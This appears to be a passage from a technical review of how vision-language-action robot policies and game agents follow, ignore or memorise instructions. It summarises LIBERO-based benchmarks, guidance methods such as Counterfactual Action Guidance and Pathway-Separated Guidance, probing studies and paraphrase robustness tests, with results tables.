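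Researchers trained the game-playing agent GATA once with the normal game text and once with the recipe and other directions deleted. Its points and completion rate were about the same both times. The agent trained with the normal text had opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, so it usually had no way of knowing what to cook. On the harder of the two levels, its completion rate was only about half what would be expected from its points.

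An agent might be able to follow a recipe but never open the cookbook. Tuli, Li and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following in Text-Based Games*, a shorter version of the work, by forcing GATA to open the cookbook on its first move. Its results did not improve, even though its graph now contained the recipe's requirements. But an agent did much better than GATA when the researchers translated the recipe into a formal checklist, crossed off each step as the agent completed it, and added a reward for following it. When they did not cross off completed steps, it did worse than the ordinary agents. The scene did not reveal the recipe in these games, so the scene shortcut can't fully explain why agents ignore instructions, and rewards and the form of the instruction also matter.

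### Asking for something else

A counterfactual instruction asks the robot to do something feasible other than the task usually trained in that scene, which makes it more natural than a blank instruction. If the robot does the usual task anyway, it almost certainly ignored the instruction.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such requests, LIBERO-CF, on LIBERO's scenes. It has 50 tasks in four suites. The requests are for objects that were only background in training (CF-Spatial), a different grocery item (CF-Object), new targets in longer tasks (CF-Long), and objects that never appeared in fine-tuning (CF-OOD). Each policy gets 50 attempts per task.

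The benchmark measures choice, the share of attempts in which the gripper touches the requested object, and completion, the share in which the robot finishes the requested task. Fang and colleagues also computed both rates for the usual task, which the instructions did not request. The table shows averages over the four suites and includes X-VLA, a smaller model they also tested.

| Policy | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Touches usual object | Completes usual task |
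|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the usual task far more often than the one in the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did so almost 200 times as often. Low completion of the requested task alone would be weak evidence that a policy ignores instructions, because a robot may understand "pick up the cookies" and still lack the skill to grasp the box. The choice rates and the high completion rates for a task nobody requested are much harder to explain by a lack of skill.

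The averages combine suites with very different results. In CF-Spatial, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts and the usual one in 37.1% (it sometimes touched both). In CF-Object, the figures were 6.0% and 59.4%. So π0 responds to new requests in some familiar scenes, which contradicts the strong reading of the information bound, but it hardly responds to them in others.

Fang and colleagues also recorded where π0.5 closed its gripper across 50 attempts in CF-Spatial. The grasps clustered tightly around the usual object when the model received the usual instruction, and still centred on that object when it received none. With a counterfactual instruction, they spread over both the requested object and the usual one. The instruction therefore affected where the arm moved, but often not enough to redirect it from the usual object.

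If the usual object attracts the arm, removing it should help. The researchers took it out of the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same requests. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, choice rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and completion from 20.0% to 40.0%. For π0.5 alone, completion rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies were evidently more capable of these tasks than their first scores indicated. Choice could have risen partly because an arm with fewer objects in reach is more likely to touch the right one by accident. Testing the same reduced scenes with an empty instruction would measure this effect.

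Fei and colleagues ran a similar test, called goal replacement. They took scenes from LIBERO-Object and asked for a different item already in the scene, such as butter instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell the most. In all five example runs they describe, the robot put the original item in the basket.

*LIBERO-PRO* replaces the instruction with nonsense. When the researchers typed "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd" instead of a request for the salad dressing, the arm followed almost the same path and picked up the salad dressing. This is only one task, from the suite where the scene reveals the most about the task, and the paper gives no success rates for it. When the researchers took the salad dressing away, the arm still closed its gripper on the empty spot. The arm may have been relying on the rest of the scene, or the words "salad dressing" may have triggered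 a memorised movement. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) treats these as separate failures.

The problem also occurs outside simulation. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real arm, using the mix described above (20 demonstrations of one task and one of each alternative), and made each request ten times. In one scene, three identical cups stood in a row, and the task with 20 demonstrations was to pick up the middle one. The robot went to the middle cup eight times out of ten when asked for the left cup, and seven times out of ten when asked for the right.

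In another scene, the practised task was to pick up a can of Coke, and the alternatives were Sprite and Fanta. The robot went to the requested can in 19 of 20 attempts. The data was equally imbalanced, so imbalance alone doesn't determine whether a policy ignores a request. Pretraining on images and text may have taught the model the names of drinks better than the meanings of left and right.

Longer tasks gave the robot more chances to follow its usual routine instead of the instruction. After training on "Put the apple on the tray and then put the banana on the tray", the robot often added the banana when the instruction mentioned only the apple. When the instruction reversed the order, it often started with the apple anyway.

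### When surviving a rewording is a bad sign

An agent that understands its instructions should do the same task when someone rewords them, but so will an agent that ignores them, and more reliably, because no change of wording can affect it. A stable score under rewording is therefore ambiguous until another test shows that the agent changes what it does when the requested task changes.

Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under seven kinds of disturbance, including moved cameras, dimmed lights and reworded instructions. Rewording lowered performance by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest loss, and barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. They considered three explanations: the policy might be good at language, pick out a few keywords, or ignore the instruction entirely.

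The researchers doubted that the agent was relying on keywords, because some of their rewordings replaced every important noun. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" began "propel the flat surface used for holding food" and never mentioned a plate or a stove. The results with blank instructions and replaced goals supported the third explanation.

Their detailed results also support it. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on Object, 87.0% on Long, 80.5% on Spatial and 53.2% on Goal. A policy that was good at language should not do so much worse on Goal, where the sentences are no harder. Goal differs from the other suites in that the policy has to use the instruction. It was also the worst suite under rewording for seven of the ten policies. *LIBERO-PRO* found the same kind of stability in its own tests of reworded instructions and altered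 objects, and calls it illusory.

### Amplifying what the instruction changes

The grasp positions of π0.5 suggest a remedy. If the instruction does shift the arm towards the requested object, but not far enough, a program could measure the shift and enlarge it. Fang and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Action Guidance, which they adapted from a technique for making image generators follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the system computes one action with the instruction, a_cond, and one without it, a_uncond. It then carries out

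a_CAG = a_uncond + ω (a_cond − a_uncond)

The number ω sets how strongly the instruction influences the robot's actions. At ω = 0 the robot acts on the image alone, and at ω = 1 it behaves like the ordinary policy. Above 1, the formula extrapolates beyond the ordinary policy.

Suppose the image alone would send the gripper 10 cm to the left, towards the usual object, and the instruction reduces that to 6 cm. The instruction has shifted the action 4 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the gripper goes 4 cm to the left, and with ω = 3 it goes 2 cm to the right. If the instruction had made no difference, the term in brackets would be zero and no value of ω would change the action.

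The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with the text removed, which needs no extra training, or from a separate policy trained on images alone. The table shows both versions for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF, with ω = 1.5.

| Version of π0.5 | Touches requested object | Completes requested task | Completes usual task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Guidance, same policy without text | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
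| Guidance, separate image-only policy | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

The guidance stopped agents from doing the usual task more often than it got them to do the requested one. With the separate policy, completion of the usual task fell by 24.7 points, while completion of the requested task rose by only 8.5, so more attempts ended with neither task done. Guidance helped OpenVLA-OFT less, and instructions had affected this model the least to begin with. Even with ω = 3, its choice rate reached only 11.3% and its completion rate 2.1%.

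On the real arm, guidance raised the choice score by an average of 9.4 points and the completion score by an average of 17.2 points. The robot still had difficulty with the row of cups. When asked for the left or right cup, it went to the correct one in 7 of 20 requests, compared with 5 of 20 before guidance.

Fang and colleagues also tried the standard method from image generation, in which a single model is trained with its text randomly removed part of the time and then predicts actions both with and without the instruction. Choice on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. They attribute the drop to weaker language conditioning, which makes sense, since training on blank instructions in scenes that reveal the task gives the policy more practice at acting without language.

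The method computes two actions, which takes 1.6 to 1.7 times as long as computing one, and the separate policy nearly doubles the memory use. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate. The method is also limited in principle, because the formula amplifies whatever the instruction contributes. If the words only retrieve a memorised movement, the robot will make that movement more strongly.

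### Training actions to identify their instruction

*LangForce* changes the training instead. An action that follows an instruction should be more likely with that instruction than without it, so the method adds a reward for the ratio of the two probabilities:

log [π(a | v, l) / p(a | v)] = log p(l | a, v) − log p(l | v)

Here p(a | v) is the probability of the action given the image alone. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. Its average over the data is the mutual information I(l; a | v) from the bound.

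In a scene with ten equally likely tasks, an action that reveals the task scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In a scene with only one task, the instruction is already certain, so both terms are zero and no action is rewarded. The objective can therefore only make fuller use of ambiguity that the dataset already contains.

To estimate the two probabilities with one model, the researchers insert 64 extra tokens that summarise the input for the part of the network that produces movements. When these tokens come before the instruction in the sequence, they can draw only on the image. When they come after it, they can draw on both. The training loss combines the two arrangements:

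L = (1 − λ) L_both + λ L_image − β L_ratio

L_both is the error in copying the demonstrated movement with the instruction, and L_image is the error without it. L_ratio is the reward, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The trained robot uses only the arrangement with the instruction, so it runs as fast as before.

The program matches the formula less closely than it appears to. In practice, L_ratio measures how well the model predicts the instruction from the image and the 64 tokens when those tokens have access only to the image. The tokens then summarize the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. Better results would therefore show that the training recipe works, but wouldn't confirm that it works for the reason given in the derivation.

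On SimplerEnv, the full method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%, a gain of 11.3 points. The paper also gives the gain as 8.8 points in one place, but its results table supports 11.3. Adding the 64 tokens without the new objective gave 57.5%, so the objective accounts for 9.0 points. (The paper's discussion of that comparison uses 63.5% for the full method, which also doesn't match the table.) Success rose from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

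These are completion rates on the benchmarks' standard tasks, so they don't directly show that the policy relies more on its instructions. The tests on a real arm are more direct evidence, because several possible targets were in view. After training on green, blue and yellow blocks, the robot picked up a red one in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for the ordinary policy. With four vegetables, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120.

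*LangForce* offers further evidence, but it is weaker than it appears. On LIBERO-Goal, the researchers measured how badly each model predicts the instruction from the image, and the error rose from 8.51 to 9.47 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Both models had largely lost the ability to predict the text, since someone who knew the ten instructions and considered them equally likely would have an error of only 2.3 nats for the entire sentence. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the models' uncertainty over the ten tasks, although *LangForce* interprets it as healthy uncertainty about which task is wanted.

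Both remedies try to get more from data in which one task dominates each scene. *LangForce* describes collecting more ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution, and a small experiment by Fang and colleagues shows that even a few demonstrations can help. They varied the number of demonstrations for each of four neglected real-robot tasks (picking up the left or right cup, and putting a cup on the plate or in the basket). π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations, 8 with one per task, and 22 with two. Adding guidance raised those numbers to 8, 20 and 30.

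## Instructions that retrieve a memorised behaviour

Amplifying an instruction helps only if the instruction steers the arm towards the right object, which it sometimes doesn't. Allada and colleagues noted that a policy could learn "ketchup" as the name of one of the two places where LIBERO-Object puts its targets, and *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that several policies do something very similar.

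Such a policy takes an instruction shortcut. The instruction changes where the arm goes, but the policy retrieves a stored place or movement instead of locating the named object in the current scene. Of the failures researchers have observed in robot policies, this is the closest to using language as a code for trained tasks.

### Moving the object, then changing the request

Moving the target is not enough to show that an instruction retrieves a memorised behaviour. Suppose a policy learned "pick up the alphabet soup" in one scene, and a tester then swaps the soup with the butter. If the arm goes to the soup's old place and grabs the butter, either the look of the scene or the word "soup" could have triggered the movement.

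A second test separates the two. The tester restores the scene and asks for another object in it, such as the orange juice. In the juice's own training scenes, it always stood at the other of the two places, but here it stands at a third.

| How the policy chooses | Soup moved, soup requested | Original scene, juice requested |
|---|---|---|
| By the scene | Goes to the soup's old place | Goes to the soup |
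| By a code | Goes to the soup's old place | Goes to the juice's training place |
| By finding the named object | Goes to the soup | Goes to the juice |

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* applies both tests to six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks, with 100 or 200 attempts per model on each test. It records where the gripper first closes, so a clumsy grasp doesn't count against a correct choice. The six include models already discussed, along with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs movements as a sequence of tokens, and two small models, SmolVLA and TurboVLA.

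| Policy | Target moved: closes on the target | Target moved: closes at its old place | New request: closes at the usual target's place | New request: closes at the requested object's training place | New request: closes on the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 100% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
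| π0-FAST | 0% | 99.5% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 60.5% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

Five of the six policies look the same on the first test. On the second, three mostly follow the scene and three, all from the π family, mostly follow a code. None of the six reliably finds the named object, though π0.5 sometimes reaches a target that has moved.

Training data may partly explain the split. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA versions in these tests had trained only on LIBERO-Object, where the scene is enough to identify the task. The π models had also trained on LIBERO-Goal, where a policy has to use the instruction.

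The tests also don't prove that an arbitrary string would have worked as well as "orange juice" for the π models. Finding out would require retraining them with other labels.

### Why π0.5 returns to the old place

One possible explanation is that π0.5 can no longer tell which object a name refers to. To check this, the researchers measured how strongly the tokens of an object's name attended to the patches of the camera image that show the object. Attention weights determine how much each token in a transformer draws on each of the others.

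When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from its name to its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, the image patches showing the named object received 6.4 times the image's average attention, compared with 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. So the attention depended on the name and followed the object, but the arm still usually went to the old place.

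In π0, the figure was 0.8 times the average, whichever object the instruction named. The difference existed before either model was trained on LIBERO. π0.5's broader training data may have preserved the link between names and objects, although the study doesn't test this.

Attention to an object doesn't show that the arm uses the object's location. To test that, the researchers blocked connections inside π0.5. An instruction can reach the part of the network that produces movements by two routes:

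- On the image route, image tokens first read the instruction, and the action tokens then read the image tokens. The words can mark the relevant part of the picture this way.
- On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction themselves.

Blocking a route means setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer. The picture and the sentence stay the same, and the other route stays open. If the arm doesn't use the object's location, blocking the image route should change nothing. If the direct route sends the arm to the old place, blocking that route should help.

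The table shows the results of 200 attempts per row with the target moved.

| Open routes | First closes on the target | First closes at its old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Direct route only | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Image route only | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Neither | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The count of closes on the target excludes reaches to the target in two of the five tasks, because the swap puts the target at the other training location, where a policy might reach it by repeating a memorised movement. This is why the count can be only 64 when 81 tasks were completed.

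Without the image route, π0.5 lost all 29 correct reaches, so it had been using the object's location. Without the direct route, correct reaches more than doubled and returns to the old place fell by almost half. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* concludes that the direct route carries the shortcut and usually overrides the information from the image.

The last row complicates this account, because the arm still went to the old place 86 times when both routes were blocked and the instruction couldn't affect its movement. The look of the scene must also draw the arm there, and the direct route strengthens that tendency.

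In the original scenes, with every object in its usual place, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct route. In a repeat, it reached the target in 213 of 250 attempts without the image route. In a familiar scene, recalling an object's usual place and finding the object lead to the same spot, so a standard test can't show which of them the policy relies on. For the same reason, training doesn't penalise the policy for relying on recall.

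In another experiment, the researchers blocked the image route, moved the alphabet soup, and varied the instruction on the direct route. When that route carried the soup instruction, the gripper first closed at the soup's old place in 29 of 50 attempts. It never did so when the route carried another object's instruction or none.

When the direct route carried another object's instruction in the orange juice task, the gripper closed at that object's training place all 50 times, compared with 30 times when the route carried nothing. This is the most direct evidence that an instruction can retrieve a place, but it comes from only two tasks, and in each, only one of the two instructions clearly drew the gripper towards its own training place.

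The explanation also doesn't apply to π0. When its direct route was blocked, 198 of its 200 first gripper closes were still at the old place, and none were on the moved target. So one policy can make this mistake because it fails to locate the object, and another because something outweighs the location it has found.

### Guidance that treats the two routes separately

Fang and colleagues' guidance amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. In π0.5, that effect has two parts, which can point in opposite directions. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* proposes a remedy, Pathway-Separated Guidance, which strengthens one part and removes the other.

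π0.5 makes a movement by starting from random noise and refining it in ten steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity v, the direction and amount by which to change the movement. The method computes this prediction three times: normally, with the object names hidden from the main camera's image tokens (v_no-image), and with the direct route blocked (v_no-direct). The differences give the effect of each route:

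g = v − v_no-image

d = v − v_no-direct

The robot then uses

v_PSG = v + a·g − b·d

with a = 5 and b = 1. The method needs no further training, and nobody has to tell it where the object is.

Suppose the soup's old position is to the left of the gripper and the soup is now to the right. The normal prediction is 6 cm to the left. With the image route blocked, it would be 7 cm to the left, so that route contributes 1 cm to the right. With the direct route blocked, it would be 2 cm to the left, so that route contributes 4 cm to the left. The formula adds five times the first contribution to the normal prediction and subtracts the second, which sends the gripper 3 cm to the right. If the two effects simply add up, the instruction as a whole pushed the arm 3 cm to the left, so amplifying all of it would have made the error worse.

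Something similar happened in the real alphabet soup task. Fang and colleagues' method reduced correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50, and most of the wrong reaches went to the butter, which was now in the soup's old position. The same method raised correct reaches for the orange juice from 14 to 47, so its effect depends on which contribution is larger.

The next table compares the methods over all ten LIBERO-Object tasks with the target moved. The last column gives success on the four standard LIBERO suites.

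| Version of π0.5 | Reaches the moved target | Completes the task | Standard LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 22.0% | 16.6% | 96.7% |
| Guidance with the whole instruction | 26.6% | 16.4% | 87.7% |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | 52.6% | 40.8% | 95.2% |

The researchers chose the two weights using some of the tasks and starting states that were also in the evaluation. On attempts where neither the task nor the starting state had been used to choose the weights, reaching rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and completion from 13.9% to 28.2%. The gain is therefore real, but somewhat smaller than in the headline figures. It was smaller still when the scene stayed the same and the request changed, with reaching rising from 44.6% to 50.4% on average across three suites.

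Results also varied widely by object around this average. Reaches for the milk went from 0 to 46 out of 50, while reaches for the salad dressing, the BBQ sauce and the ketchup stayed at 0. The researchers found that the name "BBQ sauce" drew no more attention to the bottle than other names did, so the method had nothing useful to amplify. On π0, whose name attention is weak in general, the method produced 6 reaches in 500 attempts and no completed tasks.

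### Retrieval in GR00T N1.7

The problem isn't confined to the π family. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, compared π0.5 with GR00T N1.7, a VLA from the chip company NVIDIA. They describe a kind of lookup that extends the task code to instructions outside the training set. In terms of stored behaviours, it amounts to

π(a | o, l) = βₖ(a | o), where k is the training instruction nearest to l

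The robot performs the behaviour stored for the trained instruction whose representation in the network is nearest to that of the request. A reworded request is usually still nearest to the original instruction, so the robot does the right task. When the request is for something new, the robot does the task of whichever trained instruction is nearest.

Chen and colleagues tested this by changing an object, a verb, a destination or the positions of things, then labelling what the robot did in 381 attempts per model. π0.5 carried out the changed task, or came close, in 27% of attempts. It did the original task in 52%, another task from its training in 15%, and a mixture in 1%. GR00T N1.7 did what the change required in 14% and fell back on familiar behaviour in 73%. A second person labelled 117 of the π0.5 attempts, and in 91% of them agreed with the original label on whether the behaviour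 was familiar.

Repeating the original task is weak evidence that the instruction retrieved a memorised behaviour, because the scene could have triggered it. The LIBERO-Goal attempts are stronger evidence, because only the instruction distinguishes the tasks there. Out of 120 attempts, π0.5 did the original task 55 times, another trained task 44 times, and the changed task 15 times. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, it did another trained task in 21 of 30 attempts. These switches to other trained tasks suggest that π0.5 was not ignoring the instruction.

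A result from *Encoded but Not in Control* is consistent with this. The researchers replaced object names with random nouns, so "put the bowl on the stove" became something like "put the umbrella on the stove". In LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 still did the original task 81.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% when a random sentence replaced the whole instruction. The unchanged words were apparently enough to retrieve the trained behaviour.

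The memorised behaviour still responds to where the object is. In nine attempts, Chen and colleagues put the wrong object at the target's usual place and then shifted it by 10 cm. The arm followed the wrong object to its new position all nine times. A policy of this kind repeats a memorised choice and uses its camera to carry it out, so it can look competent while picking up the wrong object.

Their paper also reports a fault in *LIBERO-PRO*'s released code. The code took the instruction from the file name, so the policy received the original sentence in the tests with reworded or changed requests. Scores from the uncorrected code on those two tests are therefore not evidence of how the policy uses language. With the fault corrected, π0.5 averaged 96% on reworded instructions but only 26% on changed tasks. A hand-written program given the positions of all objects solved 90 of 100 changed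 tasks on the Object suite, where π0.5 scored 11%, so the requests were feasible.

### Training one instruction in several layouts

Training on more demonstrations of the same kind does not stop a policy from retrieving memorised behaviour. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of the LIBERO demonstrations, its success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 points below its normal score. They attribute this to the data, which pairs each instruction with a narrow set of movements. A policy can then copy the demonstrations without learning how the movement should depend on the scene.

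Training on several instructions in one scene, as in LIBERO-Goal, can keep an agent from inferring the task from the scene alone. Keeping it from replaying a memorised movement for each instruction requires training on the same instruction in several layouts that call for different movements.

Chen and colleagues made such data by mirroring or shifting simulated scenes, replaying the transformed movements, and keeping the replays that succeeded. They also trained on each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update. In a comparison with equal training, average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. Success on changed tasks rose less, from 21% to 28%.

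The effect was larger on a real arm. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations and then had to pick up objects from positions that none of the demonstrations included. The policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. The policy trained on four layouts, with 100 demonstrations in each, succeeded in 30, and pairing the demonstrations raised that to 35.

The layouts have to look different as well. An early version mirrored the Object scenes front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%, presumably because the policy could no longer distinguish which movement each scene required.

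The policy also doesn't learn distinctions that its training data never required. When asked to put the bowl somewhere new in LIBERO-Spatial, the retrained π0.5 completed the old placement in 3 of 30 attempts, compared with 29 before retraining. But when the instruction named a different object, it still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in training mentions the same black bowl, so the policy could complete the tasks without using the object's name.

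### Information that is present and information that is used

*Encoded but Not in Control* tests whether π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 fetch the wrong object because the requested name gets lost inside the network. In each LIBERO-Object scene, the researchers asked in turn for the five objects other than the usual one. π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of attempts and for the usual one in 86.5%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 1.3% and 96.5%. Results on real arms were similar.

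The π0.5 figures are hard to reconcile with *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, in which π0.5 usually went to the newly named object's training place when the request changed. The choice of requests explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* used only pairs of objects with different training places. The suite has just two such places, so many other requests name an object whose training place is where the usual target stands. For those requests, both shortcuts lead to the same wrong object.

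The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly in both models, before and after fine-tuning on the test tasks, so both models still encoded the object's name.

This is less informative than it sounds, because the probes read the internal states of the instruction's tokens, which include the name. A policy whose actions didn't depend on the instruction at all could pass the same test. The probes could also identify the name without the network having matched it to anything in the image.

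*Encoded but Not in Control* found that, after fine-tuning, the internal states were organised more by scene and less by requested object. In one example, the instruction asked for the BBQ sauce, but attention from its name stayed on the tomato sauce. That example may not be typical, since the BBQ sauce is one of the objects for which attention from the name also failed in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. *Encoded but Not in Control* states that its analyses do not establish a cause.

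Chen and colleagues took 45 LIBERO-Goal attempts in which π0.5 had done another trained task, and compared its internal state with the states that the ten training instructions produce in the same scene. The closest match was the task the robot actually did in 34 cases, whereas comparing the words alone identified it in 22. This result is only a correlation. Finding out whether the network uses the information requires changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes, and they did that test too.

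They then replaced the model's internal state throughout an attempt with the state from a different task. The arm ended up nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 attempts with π0.5 and in 121 of 200 with GR00T N1.7. This never happened without the replacement, so the state helps determine where the arm goes. However, no attempt completed the other task, and the replacement included an old camera image as well as an instruction, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction. In a test on recorded frames from the real arm, swapping only the instruction redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, while swapping only the image did so in about one fifth.

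In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, π0.5 does use the location of the moved object, since its correct reaches vanish when the image route is blocked, but other influences usually outweigh it. Attention measurements would not have revealed this, because blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches but hardly changed the action tokens' attention to the moved object.

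## The same task in different words

"Turn on the stove" and "switch on the hob" mean the same thing. An agent that knows the words should respond to both in the same way, even if only one of them appeared in its training. An agent that uses instructions as codes for trained tasks succeeds with the new wording only if it happens to match that wording to the right task.

A policy is invariant to paraphrase if it succeeds equally often however someone words the task. Let L_t be the set of instructions that ask for task t, and S_t(l) the policy's success rate on that task with instruction l. Invariance on t means

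S_t(l) = S_t(l′) for all l and l′ in L_t

An agent that uses language as a general task representation must behave at least roughly the same way when a task is reworded, because people who have never seen the training sentences won't reproduce them. But this consistency isn't sufficient evidence of general use, since a policy that ignores its instructions or has memorised many phrasings of each task can also show it.

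Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, use a simple check to expose policies that ignore their instructions. They keep the scene and the success test of one task but give the policy the training instruction for another. If it succeeds anyway, it didn't need the right instruction. The share of its success that depends on language is

(S_right − S_wrong) / S_right

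A policy that succeeds 80% of the time with the right instruction and 20% with the wrong one has a share of 75%. This is an upper limit, because a wrong instruction can also cause a policy to fail when it would have succeeded with no instruction.

For OpenVLA, the model that OpenVLA-OFT builds on, the share was at least 97% on all four LIBERO suites, and rewording lowered its score by 15.6 to 38.0 points. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share was 100% on Goal and 2% on Object, and rewording clearly lowered its score only on Goal, by 10.4 points. π0.5's score also fell clearly only on Goal, by 7.2 points, but its share on Object was 67%, and rewording did no harm there. π0.5's stable score on Object is therefore some evidence that it copes with new wording, but OpenVLA-OFT's is not. Even so, π0.5 may only be using the reworded sentence to retrieve a memorised place.

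### From template sentences to human requests

Researchers tested agents on human wording before VLAs existed. *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá et al., 2020) trained agents in a simulated room on sentences from fixed templates, then gave them requests that people had typed. In the harder of the two tasks, the room contains three movable objects, plus a bed and a tray, all at random positions, and the agent must follow instructions such as "put a mug on the tray". The templates use 19 different words, and the human requests use 180. One person, referring to a train, typed "Place a toyvehicle on the bed".

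Some agents learned their word vectors from scratch, while others took them from BERT, whose weights stayed fixed so that training on templates couldn't overwrite what it had learned from text. Some agents also trained with simulated typing errors, in which each letter had a 1% chance of changing to a letter on a neighbouring key. The table gives success rates. An agent that put a random object in a random place would score 17%.

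| Sentence encoder | Template sentences | Synonym for the object | Synonym for the destination | Both synonyms | Human requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, from scratch | 99% | 48% | 9% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, from scratch, with typing errors | 97% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, vectors averaged | 99% | 94% | 74% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT, extra attention layer, with typing errors | 98% | 88% | 79% | 70% | 70% |

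All four agents performed about the same on the template sentences. When both nouns were replaced, the two agents trained from scratch scored 3% and 13%, below the 17% for random placement, while the two BERT agents succeeded more than half the time. Pretraining on text evidently gave the BERT agents the meaning of words they had never acted on.

The scores on human requests are harder to interpret. An agent trained with typing errors but not pretrained on text did better than the simpler BERT agent, so this test partly measures tolerance of bad spelling. The best agent scored 70%, about the same as the 69% people scored on the same requests, although only five people took part. Some requests were too vague for anyone to follow, such as asking for "a toy" when every object could be one.

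It probably helped that the objects were in different places in each training episode, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a location, and that the scene never revealed which object to move. A VLA fine-tuned on LIBERO usually gets only one sentence per task, and its scenes vary much less.

### Which rewordings hurt

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of rewording for VLAs. It uses 4,092 paraphrases of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions and leaves everything else unchanged. It is based on LIBERO-Goal because a policy can't pass there by ignoring the instruction. The paraphrases change the wording of the action, the object or both. For example, "Turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cooktop", "I need the stove turned on", or just a hint, "The stove is still off".

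Kim and colleagues tested seven policies trained only on the original sentences. They also compared the arm's path in each failed attempt with the average successful path for that task, and counted the failures whose paths strayed further from that average than any successful path did.

| Policy | Original instructions | Paraphrases | Failures far from the successful path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 92.5% |
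| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four suites | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 92.2% |
| π0.5, only the action part fine-tuned | 78.6% | 39.1% | 79.5% |

Training on four times as many tasks didn't help OpenVLA-OFT handle new wording. Freezing π0.5's vision-language model didn't help either, which is surprising given Hill and colleagues' success with frozen BERT weights.

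Changing the object's name lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal, scored 90.0% when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 41.7% when it used another. Across the seven policies, this gap ranged from 19.8 to 51.0 points. Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% across the policies with the original action phrase to about 48% with questions and hints.

This explains why studies report such different losses for the same policy. Li, Tan and colleagues left references to objects unchanged and found that OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points on Goal, while Kim and colleagues often replaced the objects' names and found a loss of 33.2 points. Saying that a policy "handles paraphrases" therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of paraphrases were tested.

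Newer models still do worse when instructions are paraphrased. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores on LIBERO-Para between 51.2% and 82.2%. The top-scoring model, UnifoLM-VLA-0, scored 15.7 points below its average on ordinary instructions, though the paper lists that result as provisional. The model that coped best with changed scenes ranked fourth on paraphrases, so robustness to changed scenes doesn't guarantee robustness to paraphrasing.

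Kim and colleagues interpret paths far from the usual one as misidentified tasks. That is plausible for many of them, but an arm can also take an unusual path while heading for the correct object, and path distance can't distinguish these cases.

### Changing a single word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for the smallest changes of wording that affect performance. In their most striking example, π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate".

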